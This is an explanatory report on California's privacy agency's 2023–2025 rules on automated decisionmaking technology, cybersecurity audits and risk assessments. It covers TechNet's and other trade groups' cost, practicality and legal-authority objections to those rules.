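# TechNet and California's rules on automated decisionmaking technology, 2023–2025

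## The law, the agency and the rules proposed in November 2024

Between 2023 and 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency ("the agency", which now also calls itself CalPrivacy) wrote rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which is roughly software that makes decisions about people or weighs heavily in human decisions about them. The same package required many businesses to assess the privacy risks of how they handle personal information, and some to complete annual cybersecurity audits. The agency acted under the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA). TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, opposed much of the package and disputed the agency's power to issue parts of it. The agency formally proposed the rules on November 22, 2024, published a narrower version in May 2025 and adopted the final rules that July.

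### TechNet

TechNet describes itself as a "national, bipartisan network of technology CEOs and senior executives". According to its *2026 State Policy Principles* (2026), its members are more than 100 American businesses, from startups to some of the world's best-known companies, with over five million employees in total. They work in information technology, artificial intelligence, e-commerce, the gig economy, finance, telehealth and several other fields. The California rules mattered to companies like these both because many sell software and because nearly all hire people.

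The association lobbies in Washington and in the states. Seven of its ten offices are in state capitals, including Sacramento. It also publishes principles for state lawmakers. The 2026 edition covers eleven areas, beginning with privacy and artificial intelligence. On privacy, TechNet wants a federal law that overrides state laws. Until there is one, it asks states to follow the comprehensive privacy laws that other states have passed and to leave enforcement to the state attorney general. That edition came out after the California rules were final, so it reflects TechNet's general outlook rather than what it asked the agency to do. California would be an awkward case for an association with these views because the state has a separate privacy regulator that both writes and enforces rules.

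### The two grants of power

The CCPA, which took effect in 2020, gave Californians the right to know what personal information a business has collected about them, to have it deleted, and to opt out of its sale. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which amended the CCPA. The CPRA added rights such as the right to correct inaccurate information, and created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The state attorney general had written the first CCPA regulations. According to the agency's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), that power passed to the agency in 2022, and the agency finished its first round of rules in March 2023. The law's term "consumers" includes employees and job applicants as well as customers.

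Section 1798.185 of the Civil Code directs the California Privacy Protection Agency to issue regulations on 22 topics, by the count in the agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), and two of them are relevant to this report.

One grant concerns cybersecurity audits and risk assessments for businesses whose processing of personal information "presents a significant risk to consumers' privacy or security", as quoted in *California adopts cybersecurity audit rule outlining reasonable cybersecurity*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. These businesses must perform an annual audit and submit risk assessments that weigh the benefits of the processing against the risks to consumers. The statute requires this weighing "with the goal of restricting or prohibiting the processing" if the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits, wording that the California Privacy Protection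 Agency (2023) reproduced in a draft that December. Under the statute, businesses need not divulge trade secrets.

The other grant is for rules governing "access and opt-out rights with respect to businesses' use of" ADMT. It expressly includes profiling and calls for businesses to answer access requests with meaningful information about the logic of the process and its likely outcome for the person.

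Citations to these grants are confusing because the paragraphs were renumbered. The grant for audits and risk assessments moved from subdivision (a)(15) to (a)(14), and the grant for ADMT moved from (a)(16) to (a)(15). So "(a)(15)" can mean either grant, depending on the date of the document. The National Law Review cited it in 2023 for audits and risk assessments, and the agency cited it in November 2024 for ADMT. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3286* (2024) probably caused the renumbering when it amended the section in July 2024 and removed the attorney general's task of adjusting the law's monetary thresholds for inflation. This report uses the new numbers, though the dispute depends on the wording of the two grants.

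### What counted as ADMT

The CCPA does not define ADMT, as the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* notes. The California Privacy Protection Agency therefore had to write a definition, which would determine how widely the ADMT rules applied. Under the agency's November 2024 *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)*, a technology was ADMT if it handled personal information and its computations carried out a decision, took the place of a human decisionmaker, or served to "substantially facilitate" a human's decision. Software substantially facilitated a decision when a human used its output as "a key factor". The text gave the example of a score that a human reviewer used as a primary factor in a significant decision about someone.

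ADMT also included profiling, which the text defined as any automated processing of personal information to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability, interests or movements.

The proposed rules excluded some tools from ADMT, among them firewalls, spellcheckers, calculators, databases and spreadsheets. But the exclusion applied only if the tool did not itself execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking or substantially facilitate it, which was the same test that defined ADMT. The agency gave two examples involving spreadsheets. An employer would be using ADMT if it ran a regression on data about its best managers, looked for the same characteristics among junior staff and promoted the people it found. A manager who entered the scores that colleagues gave each employee and had the spreadsheet calculate a final score would not be using ADMT, because the spreadsheet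 would only be organizing human evaluations.

### The uses that triggered duties

Using ADMT was not enough to bring a business under the ADMT rules. It had to use the technology in one of three ways.

The most familiar was a **significant decision**, one that gives or refuses a person something important in one of these areas: loans and other financial services, housing, insurance, education, employment, healthcare, criminal justice (such as posting bail bonds), and essential goods or services such as groceries and fuel. Employment covered hiring, promotion, pay, work assignments, demotion, suspension and termination.

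**Extensive profiling**, which did not have to involve a decision, covered systematic observation of workers, students and applicants, systematic observation of places open to the public, and profiling for behavioral advertising. Behavioral advertising included advertising based on a person's activity within a company's own websites and apps, as well as tracking across different companies' sites.

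The proposed rules also covered **training**, meaning the processing of personal information to train ADMT that is "capable of being used" to make significant decisions, establish a person's identity, identify or profile people by their physical or biological characteristics, or generate deepfakes. A developer could fall under the rules because of what its system could do, even if no one had used it that way.

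The duties varied with the use:

| Use of ADMT | Pre-use notice | Right to opt out | Right of access | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decision | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for security and fraud, human appeal, and some uses in admissions, hiring, work assignment and pay | Yes | Yes |
| Profiling of workers, students and applicants | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for security and fraud, and for some assessments of performance | Yes | Yes |
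| Profiling in public places | Yes | Yes, with an exception for security and fraud | Yes | Yes |
| Profiling for behavioral advertising | Yes | Yes, without exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Yes, in a shorter form | Yes, without exceptions | No | Yes |

### The duties themselves

A business had to give the **pre-use notice** prominently, before processing anyone's information with the technology. The notice had to state the specific purpose ("to improve our services" was not specific enough), explain the rights to opt out and to get access, and describe in plain language the system's logic, the key parameters that affected its output, and the part humans played in using that output.

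If a person opted out before processing began, the business could not begin it. If the person opted out later, the business had to stop within 15 business days. It could not keep or use the information the system had already processed, and it had to pass the request on to its service providers.

The right of **access** entitled a person to an explanation after a business had used the technology on them. The business had to tell the person what output the system had produced about them, how the business had used it, and how the logic and key parameters applied in their case. After certain adverse decisions, such as a dismissal or the refusal of a loan, the business also had to tell the person about this right within 15 business days.

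The risk assessment requirement applied to much more than ADMT. It covered businesses that sold or shared personal information and, with some exceptions for payroll and similar purposes, those that processed sensitive personal information. Its training category was also wider, covering training for the operation of generative models such as large language models. The business had to complete the assessment before it began the processing. It had to state the benefits specifically, estimate the expected profit where possible, and weigh the benefits against the harms to consumers' privacy, taking planned safeguards into account. The text prohibited the processing if the risks outweighed the benefits. Each year the business had to send the agency a certification and abridged versions of any new or updated assessments. If the agency or the attorney general asked for the full versions, the business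 had to provide them within 10 business days.

The **cybersecurity audit** requirement depended on a business's revenue and the data it processed, whether or not it used ADMT. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *CPPA Opens Public Comment Period for CCPA Regulations*, a business needed an audit if it made at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also needed one if it reached the law's revenue threshold of $25 million and in a year processed the personal information of 250,000 consumers, or the sensitive personal information of 50,000. The auditor could be an employee but had to be independent of the work under review, and had to examine 18 components of the security program, from encryption to staff training, wherever they applied. The law firm wrote that businesses would submit the audit to the agency, but the proposed text required only a yearly certification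 that they had completed it.

The agency expected the package to reduce losses from cybercrime by about $1.5 billion in its first year and by $66.3 billion in 2036. It said the main benefits, including greater privacy, were hard to measure in dollars.

### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a company subject to the CCPA advertises a job and receives 300 applications. Software scores and ranks them. A recruiter looks at the ranking and chooses whom to hire.

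Under the November 2024 text, the software could be ADMT even though the recruiter makes the final choice. If the ranking was a key factor in that choice, the software substantially facilitated a human decision and was ADMT. The California Privacy Protection Agency illustrated the pre-use notice with a very similar example, in which a human uses a "numerical score of compatibility" as a key factor in hiring. A recruiter who read all 300 applications and only glanced at the ranking would be a harder case, because the text did not specify how much weight makes a factor "key". Hiring was on the list of significant decisions, so the duties would have applied if the software counted as ADMT.

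Before running any application through the software, the company would have had to give applicants a pre-use notice. The notice would have explained that the software produces a ranking, which parameters matter most (years of experience, for example), and how the recruiter uses the result.

Applicants could then have opted out, unless the company met the terms of one of two relevant exceptions. Under the first, the company had to let applicants appeal to a qualified human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision; the recruiter's original choice would not have counted as such an appeal. Under the second, the hiring exception, the software had to be necessary for assessing applicants' ability to do the job, and the company could use it only for that purpose. The company also had to evaluate whether the software worked as intended and did not discriminate, and adopt policies and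 training to keep it that way. If it had bought the software, it could review the vendor's evaluation instead of doing its own. An employer with a well-tested tool could therefore have avoided offering an opt-out, though it would have had to say in the notice which exception it was using.

An applicant who asked for access would have learned their score or rank, how it figured in the decision, and how the software's logic applied to them. Businesses would have had to send a notice after an adverse decision to employees they dismissed or demoted, but not to applicants they rejected, so a rejected applicant would have had to learn of the right to access from the pre-use notice.

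The company would also have needed a risk assessment before it started using the software. The requirement for a cybersecurity audit would have depended on the company's revenue and the amount of data it processed, so the ranking software would have mattered only if the applicants' data pushed the company over a threshold. A vendor that trained the software on personal information would have had its own duties, including giving the people whose information it used in training an opt-out with no exceptions.

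### Stages of the rulemaking

Most of these dates are in the California Privacy Protection Agency's record of the proceeding, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*.

- **February 10, 2023:** The agency invites preliminary comments, with a deadline of March 27.
- **December 2023:** The agency publishes draft text for its board to discuss, before any formal rulemaking.
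- **May 2024:** The agency holds three public sessions on its drafts.
- **November 8, 2024:** The board starts the formal rulemaking, as reported in Hunton's *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Holds November Meeting, Advances New Regulations*.
- **November 22, 2024:** The agency publishes the November 2024 text and opens it to comment until January 14, 2025.
- **January 13, 2025:** The agency announces more time for comments, which the California Privacy Protection Agency later attributed to the Los Angeles wildfires. The new deadline is February 19.
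- **May 9, 2025:** The agency publishes the May 2025 text for comment until June 2.
- **July 24, 2025:** The board adopts the final rules.
- **September 22, 2025:** California's Office of Administrative Law approves the rules, which take effect on January 1, 2026.

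## What TechNet asked the agency to change

TechNet commented on its own in early 2023, before the agency had published any draft rules. In February 2025 it signed a letter with 18 other trade associations. That letter contains TechNet's fullest known practical objections to the November 2024 text. The signers wanted the agency to narrow the rules drastically. They objected to the cost, the design of the cybersecurity audits, the yearly filings, and what they saw as the agency's failure to listen.

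### TechNet's letters

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Preliminary Rulemaking Activities on Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, and Automated Decisionmaking*, an index of preliminary comments from 2023, lists a 16-page comment from Dylan Hoffman of TechNet. The 59 entries also include companies such as Workday and consumer groups such as Consumer Reports. The index gives the name of each commenter and the length of each comment, but not what the commenters asked for. The agency had not yet published a draft, so TechNet cannot have been objecting to particular wording.

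No separate TechNet letter on the November 2024 text has been found. Many signers of the joint letter were also sending their own comments, but the letter does not list which ones.

No TechNet letter on the May 2025 text has turned up either, though there may be one. Part of the agency's collection of June 2025 comments runs alphabetically by sender, starting with *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT and Insurance Regulations* (2025) from NAPEO, an association of companies that handle payroll and benefits for smaller businesses. A TechNet letter would fall between those from TechFreedom, a think tank, and TransUnion, the credit bureau, where several pages have no readable text.

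The joint letter is dated February 19, 2025, the last day for comments on the November 2024 text. The California Chamber of Commerce published it (CalChamber, 2025) and signed it along with associations of banks, restaurants, retailers, carmakers and advertisers. Jose Torres, deputy executive director, signed for TechNet. The groups called the proposed rules "an existential threat to California's business environment" but proposed no replacement wording. They questioned the agency's authority in one passage and otherwise wrote mainly about whether businesses could afford the rules and make them work.

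### Costs and jobs

The official cost estimate was then $3.5 billion. The signers put the cost "in the tens of billions of dollars", arguing that the estimate covered only businesses based in California, while the CCPA also applies to out-of-state companies that do business there.

That is a fair point about who would pay, since a retailer in Texas with enough Californian customers would have to follow the same rules as one in Fresno. But the signers did not say how many such companies there were. For the total to reach even $20 billion, companies outside California would have to spend $16.5 billion, nearly five times as much as those inside it. That is possible for a law that reaches large national companies, but the letter contains no calculation to support the signers' own figure. It also omits the period the $3.5 billion covers, which makes that number hard to compare with others.

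Lilly wrote for another trade group, in *NetChoice Comment to the California Privacy Protection Agency*, that the rules would burden more than 52,000 businesses. If the $3.5 billion refers to the same businesses, the average cost would be about $67,000 each, but a company that needed a cybersecurity audit and several risk assessments would pay far more than one that needed a single assessment.

The argument about jobs is weaker. The signers cited the official estimate of about 100,000 full-time jobs lost in California and said it was "likely low by orders of magnitude", again because it left out businesses based elsewhere. Two orders of magnitude would mean ten million jobs, more than half of all the jobs in the state. Many of the jobs lost at companies based elsewhere would also be outside California, so counting those companies would not raise the state's losses in proportion.

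The signers also left out the benefits. Much of the financial case for the rules depends on the agency's forecast that cybercrime losses would be $66.3 billion lower in 2036, more than a decade ahead. The trade groups could have challenged that forecast, but they wrote only that the projections showed harm to the state's economy extending into the next decade.

By May 2025 the agency's cost estimate had fallen by about two-thirds, if the old and new totals were calculated in the same way. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which did not sign the joint letter, cited agency figures of $1.2 billion in direct costs for the revised rules, including $143 million for the rules on ADMT. The Chamber thought $143 million was much too low, because it expected many AI systems to count as ADMT even after the agency had removed direct references to AI. But on the agency's figures, almost nine-tenths of the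 cost came from other parts of the package, so the joint letter's complaints about audits and filings were more important than the public argument over AI might suggest.

The signers also argued that more rules would follow these, and asked the agency to judge the economic projections with that in mind. They were proved right in April 2026, when the agency asked for views on further rules covering privacy notices and the personal data of employees and job applicants. According to Bloomberg Law's *Top Tech Firms Oppose California Employee Data Privacy Rules*, TechNet was among the trade groups that opposed the new effort.

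### The design of the audits

The joint letter's signers objected that the agency had written its own list of controls for the cybersecurity audits instead of linking the audits to any of the internationally accepted security frameworks that many companies already use. A business would have to implement each control or explain how it was achieving an "equivalent" level of security.

According to the signers, companies take a "risk-based" approach to security rather than following a fixed list. They work out which attacks are likely and which would do the most damage, then choose their defenses accordingly. A company whose staff never take data out of the office might spend little on securing laptops and a lot on its servers. A fixed list would require it to work on both, if only to explain why it had done less about the laptops.

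The November 2024 text was less rigid than this suggests. Auditors had to examine the 18 listed components only where they applied, and the signers acknowledged that a company could offer an equivalent. Their objection is strongest as a complaint about paperwork, since the company would have to justify departing from the list even where the risk was slight.

The CCPA requires the agency to define the scope of the audit and to make sure audits are "thorough and independent". A minimum list of subjects helps the agency do this, because without one a company could steer the audit toward the parts of its security program it already knew were sound.

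In June 2025, USTelecom, a broadband association that had not signed the joint letter, suggested that the agency accept audits based on established frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and SOC 2 Type 2, a widely used security certification. This compromise would meet much of the objection without leaving each company to define its own audit. How well it protected consumers would depend on whether the chosen framework covered the same items as the agency's list.

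### Yearly filings

The joint letter also objected to requiring companies to send their audits to the agency every year. It called this "a massive cybersecurity risk" because the rules did not specify how the agency would protect what it received. Audit reports describe companies' weaknesses, so a government archive of thousands of reports would be an attractive target for hackers.

But under the November 2024 text, businesses had to file only the yearly certification, not the audit itself. McDermott Will & Emery made the same mistake, so it may have been partly due to unclear drafting. The objection applies better to risk assessments, which businesses had to file in abridged form and provide in full on request.

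The trade groups also doubted that the agency had the staff to "pore over" filings from tens of thousands of companies, or that this would be a good use of staff time. Certifications take little reading. The doubt is more serious for the abridged risk assessments, because preparing a summary that nobody reads costs money and protects no one directly. The best answer is that a filing can be useful even if staff don't routinely review it. They could consult it when investigating a complaint, and a company that knows it must file may take the assessment more seriously.

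A related question was how the board or its staff could judge whether a company had good reasons for leaving out a security control. Under the proposed text, the auditor would assess those reasons first, so the agency would not have to review every company's decision every year. It would still need technical expertise whenever it disagreed with the auditor.

The joint letter is much less detailed on the rest of the package. The signers included the articles on risk assessments and ADMT in their general complaint about cost and practicality, but they raised no specific practical objection to the pre-use notice, the opt-out or the right of access.

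### The complaint that nobody had listened

The signers called the process perhaps as distressing as the rules themselves. They wrote that companies and trade associations had spent the past year telling the board about their concerns over scope and cost, with "virtually no impact". At the most recent board meeting, they had heard that formal rulemaking would be the easiest way to make changes, but they doubted it because the drafts had changed so little. They said they were "running out of ways" to make their position clear but were still willing to work with the agency.

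The agency had had time to listen: Hutnik, Burstein and Schneider (2024), in *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI*, observed in October that it had been grappling with these subjects for more than two years. But the complaint was about the stage before the formal proposal, when the agency could collect views without having to answer them. Once it formally proposed the rules, California law required it to respond to the objections and recommendations in the public comments. The joint letter arrived at the end of the first formal comment period, so its signers could not yet know how the agency would respond.

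### Other groups' objections to the May 2025 text

Other organizations discussed the practical details in June 2025, after the agency published its narrower text. Their arguments help show what was still in dispute, but are not evidence of TechNet's views. Of the groups discussed here, only the State Privacy and Security Coalition had signed the joint letter.

**Hiring.** NAPEO gave the example of software that screens résumés for a job's minimum requirements. If applicants could opt out, a person would have to do the first screening, and the employer would lose the time the software was meant to save. NAPEO argued that the exception for businesses offering a human appeal didn't solve this, because a qualified reviewer would still have to review the applications of those who appealed.

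An opt-out would remove an application from the software at the start, while an appeal comes only after a decision and only from people who ask for one. But when 300 people apply for one job, 299 of them may have a rejection to appeal, so allowing appeals instead of opt-outs may save employers little. Employers could also avoid the opt-out requirement through a separate exception for hiring tools, but NAPEO found it too narrow and wanted one that covered all employment decisions.

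**Notices and explanations.** The State Privacy and Security Coalition warned that a public notice about security software could help people evade it. The coalition acknowledged that the new text protected trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it still wanted no notice for uses exempt from the opt-out and access rights.

The coalition also wanted to limit explanations to adverse decisions, since someone invited to an interview has suffered no harm. It argued that businesses should be able to describe the range of possible outputs in general terms instead of explaining how the system had treated a particular person. The second request would have hurt consumers more, because a rejected applicant who is told only what scores the software can produce does not learn why they were rejected. People who get what they want will seldom ask for an explanation, so exempting favorable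 decisions would save businesses little and deprive few people of anything.

**Gig work.** Uber asked the agency to remove work assignments and pay per assignment from the list of significant decisions, or at least to exempt independent contractors. Its software matches drivers with riders and prices each trip, and Uber estimated that the rules could apply to hundreds of millions of these decisions a year. It said opt-outs or appeals would slow a service that has to respond immediately, and might raise prices. It also pointed out that contractors, unlike employees, can turn down a trip or work for a competitor.

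Uber's argument is more convincing against a right to contest single trips than against any oversight of the whole system. Each decision is minor, and appealing one trip would make little sense, but over a year the same software helps determine how much a driver earns.

**Risk assessments.** NAPEO objected to requiring a risk assessment for selling or sharing any personal information, because the requirement could apply to a business just for using tracking cookies on its website. It proposed limiting the requirement to sensitive information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was more concerned about timing. Businesses had until the end of 2027 to assess their existing processing, but the Chamber found the text unclear on when they had to assess processing they started or changed before then.

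The National Payroll Reporting Consortium, whose members process the pay of roughly 48 percent of American workers, raised a problem with audits of suppliers that the joint letter had not mentioned. A payroll company may have thousands of clients, and if each client needs an audit, each auditor could send the company its own questions. The company's security staff would then spend their time producing documents. An auditor visiting for one client might also see another client's data. The consortium asked that suppliers be allowed to answer first with a standard set of security documents, with auditors following up where necessary. This modest change would have reduced duplicated work without exempting anyone from scrutiny.

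Some of the pressure on the agency was for stronger protections. OpenPolicy, which works on technology policy with startups and other companies, regretted that the agency had dropped "zero trust architecture" from the audit criteria. A system with this architecture gives each user the least access they need and keeps checking who they are. OpenPolicy wanted the agency to restore the same protections through the remaining provisions.

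## Whether the agency had the authority

TechNet's position on the agency's authority comes from two sentences in the joint letter. The signers thought it "unclear" that the agency could regulate ADMT "that is not high-risk or that does not affect privacy". They also doubted that it could create new concepts such as "behavioral advertising" and "artificial intelligence", which they said appear neither in the CCPA nor in the section that gives the agency its power to write rules. (They cited section 1798.85, evidently a slip for 1798.185.)

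The signers did not claim that the agency had no power over ADMT, or question its power to require risk assessments or cybersecurity audits. TechNet may have gone further in its own letter on the May 2025 text. The agency's collection of June 2025 comments lists that letter but contains no readable copy, so the joint letter is the best evidence of what TechNet thought.

The signers' point about vocabulary is only partly right. The CCPA defines "cross-context behavioral advertising", which is advertising based on people's activity across different companies' sites and services. It has also mentioned artificial intelligence since January 1, 2025, when an amendment added AI systems that can output personal information to the law's definition of "personal information", according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). An agency often has to define words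 that its statute does not, as this one did with ADMT. A new definition is a problem only if it extends the rules to something the statute does not let the agency regulate.

### The legal test

*CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a brief from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), contains the fullest version of the argument against the agency. CalChamber sent it on its own the day before the joint letter, which it also signed. TechNet did not sign the brief.

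CalChamber began with Government Code section 11342.2, which makes a regulation invalid unless it is "consistent and not in conflict" with the statute that authorizes it. It also cited *Naranjo v. Spectrum Security Services*, a 2023 appellate decision under which a regulation is invalid if it would "alter or amend the statute or enlarge or impair its scope". The agency accepts this test. In its *FSOR Appendix C* (2023), which answered comments on its first round of rules, it used almost the same words to reject a request about the definition of a "sale".

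There was little dispute that the agency could write some rules on audits, risk assessments and ADMT. Hutnik and colleagues, of the law firm Kelley Drye, read the CCPA as authorizing rules on all three. The dispute was over how far each grant of authority extends.

The agency also relied on two provisions that let it adopt further rules as necessary to carry out the CCPA's purposes. These provisions help with details that the grants leave open, but are less useful where voters set a limit, because a general power to further a law's purposes is a poor basis for overriding its specific terms.

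### Does "automated" mean without a human?

CalChamber argued that the agency's authority over ADMT covers only technology that is automated and makes a decision. It quoted the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines "automated" as carried out by machines or computers "without needing human control". On this view, a decision that a person can overturn is not automated, and software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision is outside the agency's authority. As an example of such software, CalChamber described a program that finds gaps in a benefits application so a case manager can ask for the missing details.

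The wording gives this argument some support. The grant, which the agency reproduced in an early draft of the rules, calls for meaningful information about the logic of "those decisionmaking processes", which suggests that the technology takes part in making a decision. But the grant also covers ADMT "including profiling", which the CCPA defines as "any form of automated processing" that evaluates a person, for example by predicting their performance at work, health or behavior. Software that predicts how well an applicant will do a job is therefore profiling that applicant, even if a recruiter makes the choice. Limiting the grant to decisions made without people would leave out much of what voters expressly included. CalChamber's benefits program supports its side better, because the program checks the form rather than evaluating the person.

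The agency gave a similar answer in its *FSOR Appendix B*, which responds to comments on the May 2025 text, saying that the grant is not limited to "solely" automated decisionmaking. Comparison with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation helps the agency. That regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". California's grant also includes profiling but does not contain the word "solely".

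CalChamber's test would also be easy to satisfy on paper. Almost every employer has someone who could overturn a rejection. If that were enough, software could reject 299 of 300 applicants without anyone reading their applications and still not count as ADMT.

The final rules removed most of this disagreement by limiting ADMT to technology that a business uses to make decisions without human involvement. Some commenters then objected that the definition was too narrow, arguing that the statute requires it to include predictions about people's behavior and performance at work, many of which the agency had left out. The objection is serious because a regulation can conflict with its statute by covering too little. The agency's general answer was that it had chosen to address a "higher-risk use of ADMT". This explains the agency's policy choice but not why the statute's words "including profiling"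 allow it.

### Was there a right to opt out of ADMT?

The CCPA has separate provisions giving people the right to opt out of the sale or sharing of their information and to limit the use of sensitive information, but no such provision for ADMT. CalChamber concluded that voters had created no separate right to opt out of ADMT, and that the agency could only explain how the existing rights apply when a business uses the technology.

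This argument is stronger than the one about the word "automated". If voters wanted a new right, one would expect them to create it in the statute and leave the details to the agency. But under CalChamber's reading, the grant of authority has very little effect. People can already opt out of the sale of their data whether or not the seller uses ADMT. An instruction to write rules on opt-out rights "with respect to businesses' use of" ADMT makes more sense if people can opt out of that use.

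The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a technology policy think tank, read the CPRA as introducing a right to opt out of automated decisionmaking, as did the agency. Gedye, Higginbotham and colleagues (2025), writing for the advocacy group Consumer Reports, quoted both grants in support of the agency's authority and cited a fuller argument by the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California. In June, Consumer Reports (2025) repeated that the rules were "well within the CPPA's authority", but regretted how much the agency had cut from them.

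### Privacy, employment and AI

TechNet's doubt about the agency's authority over ADMT that is "not high-risk" has little support in the ADMT grant, which contains no risk threshold. The phrase "significant risk" comes from the separate grant for audits and risk assessments. CalChamber also applied that standard to ADMT when it asked the agency to limit the opt-out to decisions that pose a significant risk to privacy. Voters did not write that limit into the ADMT grant, though it might be sensible policy.

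There is more reason to doubt the agency's authority over ADMT that "does not affect privacy". Proposition 24 described the agency as a regulator whose mission is to protect consumer privacy. CalChamber argued that the rules went far beyond privacy to cover bias, software testing and explanations of how software works, and so resembled the AI laws of Colorado and the European Union. It also pointed out that the state's Civil Rights Department had proposed its own rules on employment discrimination by automated systems.

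Employment is hard to exclude from the agency's authority. The CCPA protects job applicants and employees, and its definition of profiling mentions "performance at work". Voters therefore treated at least some automated judgments about workers as a privacy matter.

Whether the agency could require checks for discrimination is a closer question. Under the November 2024 text, an employer that wanted to use the hiring exception had to check that its software did not discriminate. If the agency could require an opt-out, it could presumably also set conditions for exceptions to it. But the text also required such checks for some systems that identify or profile people by their physical characteristics, whether or not the business claimed an exception. That requirement is hard to derive from a power over access and opt-outs.

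Eighteen state legislators went further than TechNet. They wrote that the agency had no authority to regulate any AI, because Proposition 24 does not mention AI and the Legislature had not granted the power since (Members of the California Legislature, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations*, 2025). But they accepted that the agency could address the "specific issue" identified in section 1798.185, and asked it to scale the ADMT rules back to that issue.

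The legislators were right that neither grant covers AI as a subject. The November 2024 text did treat AI separately from ADMT in places, which gave their objection some force. But a program that ranks job applicants is still ADMT if it uses AI. The agency removed the references to AI, citing its "discretion" and a wish to simplify the rules, and afterward said that the rules still applied when ADMT used AI.

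CalChamber also argued that the Legislature had already considered and dropped several of the same ideas. AB 2930, for example, would have required impact assessments for automated decisions, with the Civil Rights Department enforcing them. In July 2024 its sponsors removed a requirement for state bodies to report to the privacy agency. This shows that legislators disagreed about who should regulate these systems, but the failure of a bill in 2024 cannot remove a power that voters granted in 2020.

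### Advertising, training and notices

The agency's case was weakest on advertising. Voters gave people a right to opt out of having their information shared for cross-context behavioral advertising. The November 2024 text added an opt-out for advertising based on what people do within a company's own sites and apps. CalChamber gave the example of a grocery store offering pet food to someone who regularly buys pet products there.

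In the agency's favor, profiling includes predicting a person's interests and preferences, and much of this advertising relies on such predictions. But voters addressed advertising specifically and limited the opt-out to advertising based on activity across different companies. That limit would mean very little if the general grant of authority over ADMT also covered a company's advertising to its own customers. CalChamber, however, overstated its case when it claimed that the CCPA rules out any opt-out when a consumer intentionally interacts with a business. The provision it cited is part of the definition of "sharing", so it limits only the right to opt out of sharing.

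The grant of authority over ADMT concerns a business's "use" of the technology. A company that trains a system is building it, not using it to make decisions about the people in the data, so it is hard to read the grant as authorizing an opt-out from training.

CalChamber also wanted the agency to remove the pre-use notice. It argued that a right of access only requires a business to respond when someone asks, and that the CCPA is explicit where it requires advance notice. But the grant of rulemaking authority covers opt-outs as well as access, and people can't opt out of something they don't know about, so the grant supports requiring a short notice that a business uses ADMT and that people may opt out. There is less support for requiring the notice to describe the system's logic, because logic appears in the grant only in connection with access requests.

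The agency's authority for the access right itself is stronger. CalChamber objected to requiring a "plain language explanation" and cited researchers who doubt that anyone can meaningfully explain some complex models. That may make the duty hard to carry out, but the statute expressly requires "meaningful information", and an explanation that an ordinary person can't follow would hardly qualify. CalChamber had a better argument against the extra notice after a dismissal or other adverse decision, which a business would have had to send even if the person hadn't asked for anything.

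### Risk assessments

The agency's authority to require risk assessments depends on significant risk to privacy or security, not on automation or any decision. This makes it a better basis for covering training, since a company can put people's privacy at risk while building a system. CalChamber replied that there was too little evidence that training ADMT is risky. If so, the agency would have needed better evidence, but it would still have had the authority to cover training.

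TechNet's "not high-risk" objection fits the agency's authority to require risk assessments better than its authority over ADMT. The agency had to conclude that processing was risky before requiring an assessment; a business's use of a certain kind of software was not enough. It reached that conclusion for significant decisions, stating in its replies that using ADMT to make them presents a significant risk to consumers' privacy. That is easy to defend for software that decides who gets a loan, but would have been harder to defend for a store's advertising to its own customers, which the November 2024 text also covered.

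CalChamber also objected to the required contents of the assessments. For example, every assessment had to state how long the business would keep the information, and the agency suggested considering economic harms such as higher prices or lower wages. How long a company keeps data clearly bears on privacy, but wages are less clearly related. The statute's wording is mixed because it requires businesses to weigh the benefits of processing against risks to "the rights of the consumer", but ties the goal of restricting or prohibiting the processing to risks to privacy.

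The same wording in the statute makes restriction or prohibition the goal of the assessment. That is not quite the same as banning the processing outright, as the November 2024 text did when the risks outweighed the benefits. Neither TechNet nor the other signers mentioned this problem in the joint letter. In the final rules, the agency replaced the ban with the statute's statement of the goal.

The statute favors the agency on the filing of assessments. CalChamber wanted businesses to submit them only when the agency asked, but the statute requires submission "on a regular basis". The agency could decide how much to collect and how often, but it could not easily have made filing depend entirely on its own requests.

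### Cybersecurity audits

The agency's authority was clearest for the audits, because the statute requires them every year and leaves their scope to the agency. CalChamber complained that the agency's list of security measures would create general duties on subjects such as passwords and staff training, but an auditor can examine a company's passwords without prescribing what they should be.

CalChamber had a stronger argument about which businesses needed an audit. The statute requires the factors for deciding when processing is risky to include the size and complexity of the business and the nature and scope of its processing. The agency used thresholds for revenue and the number of people whose data a business processed, and described revenue as a "proxy" for size and complexity. CalChamber argued that the agency could not replace the statutory factors with proxies.

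The thresholds are imperfect proxies for risk, since a large retailer with simple systems might need an audit while a small company with riskier ones would not. But they included a lower threshold for sensitive information, which reflects the nature of the processing, and with a fixed number a business knows in advance whether it has to pay for an audit. CalChamber proposed instead to require audits where a business processed a "significant volume" of sensitive information in a risky way. That is closer to the statute's wording, but each business would have to judge for itself what counts as significant.

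CalChamber also proposed a full audit every three years, with smaller, risk-based audits in the years between. It argued that the agency's power to define the scope of an audit allows this. That seems plausible as long as the smaller audits are still "thorough", as the statute requires.

### The dissent on the board

The board voted 4–1 on November 8, 2024 to begin formal rulemaking. Alastair Mactaggart cast the dissenting vote, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California's Privacy Regulatory Odyssey Continues* (2024). His objections attracted attention because he was an architect of the CCPA and had helped draft the language the board was applying.

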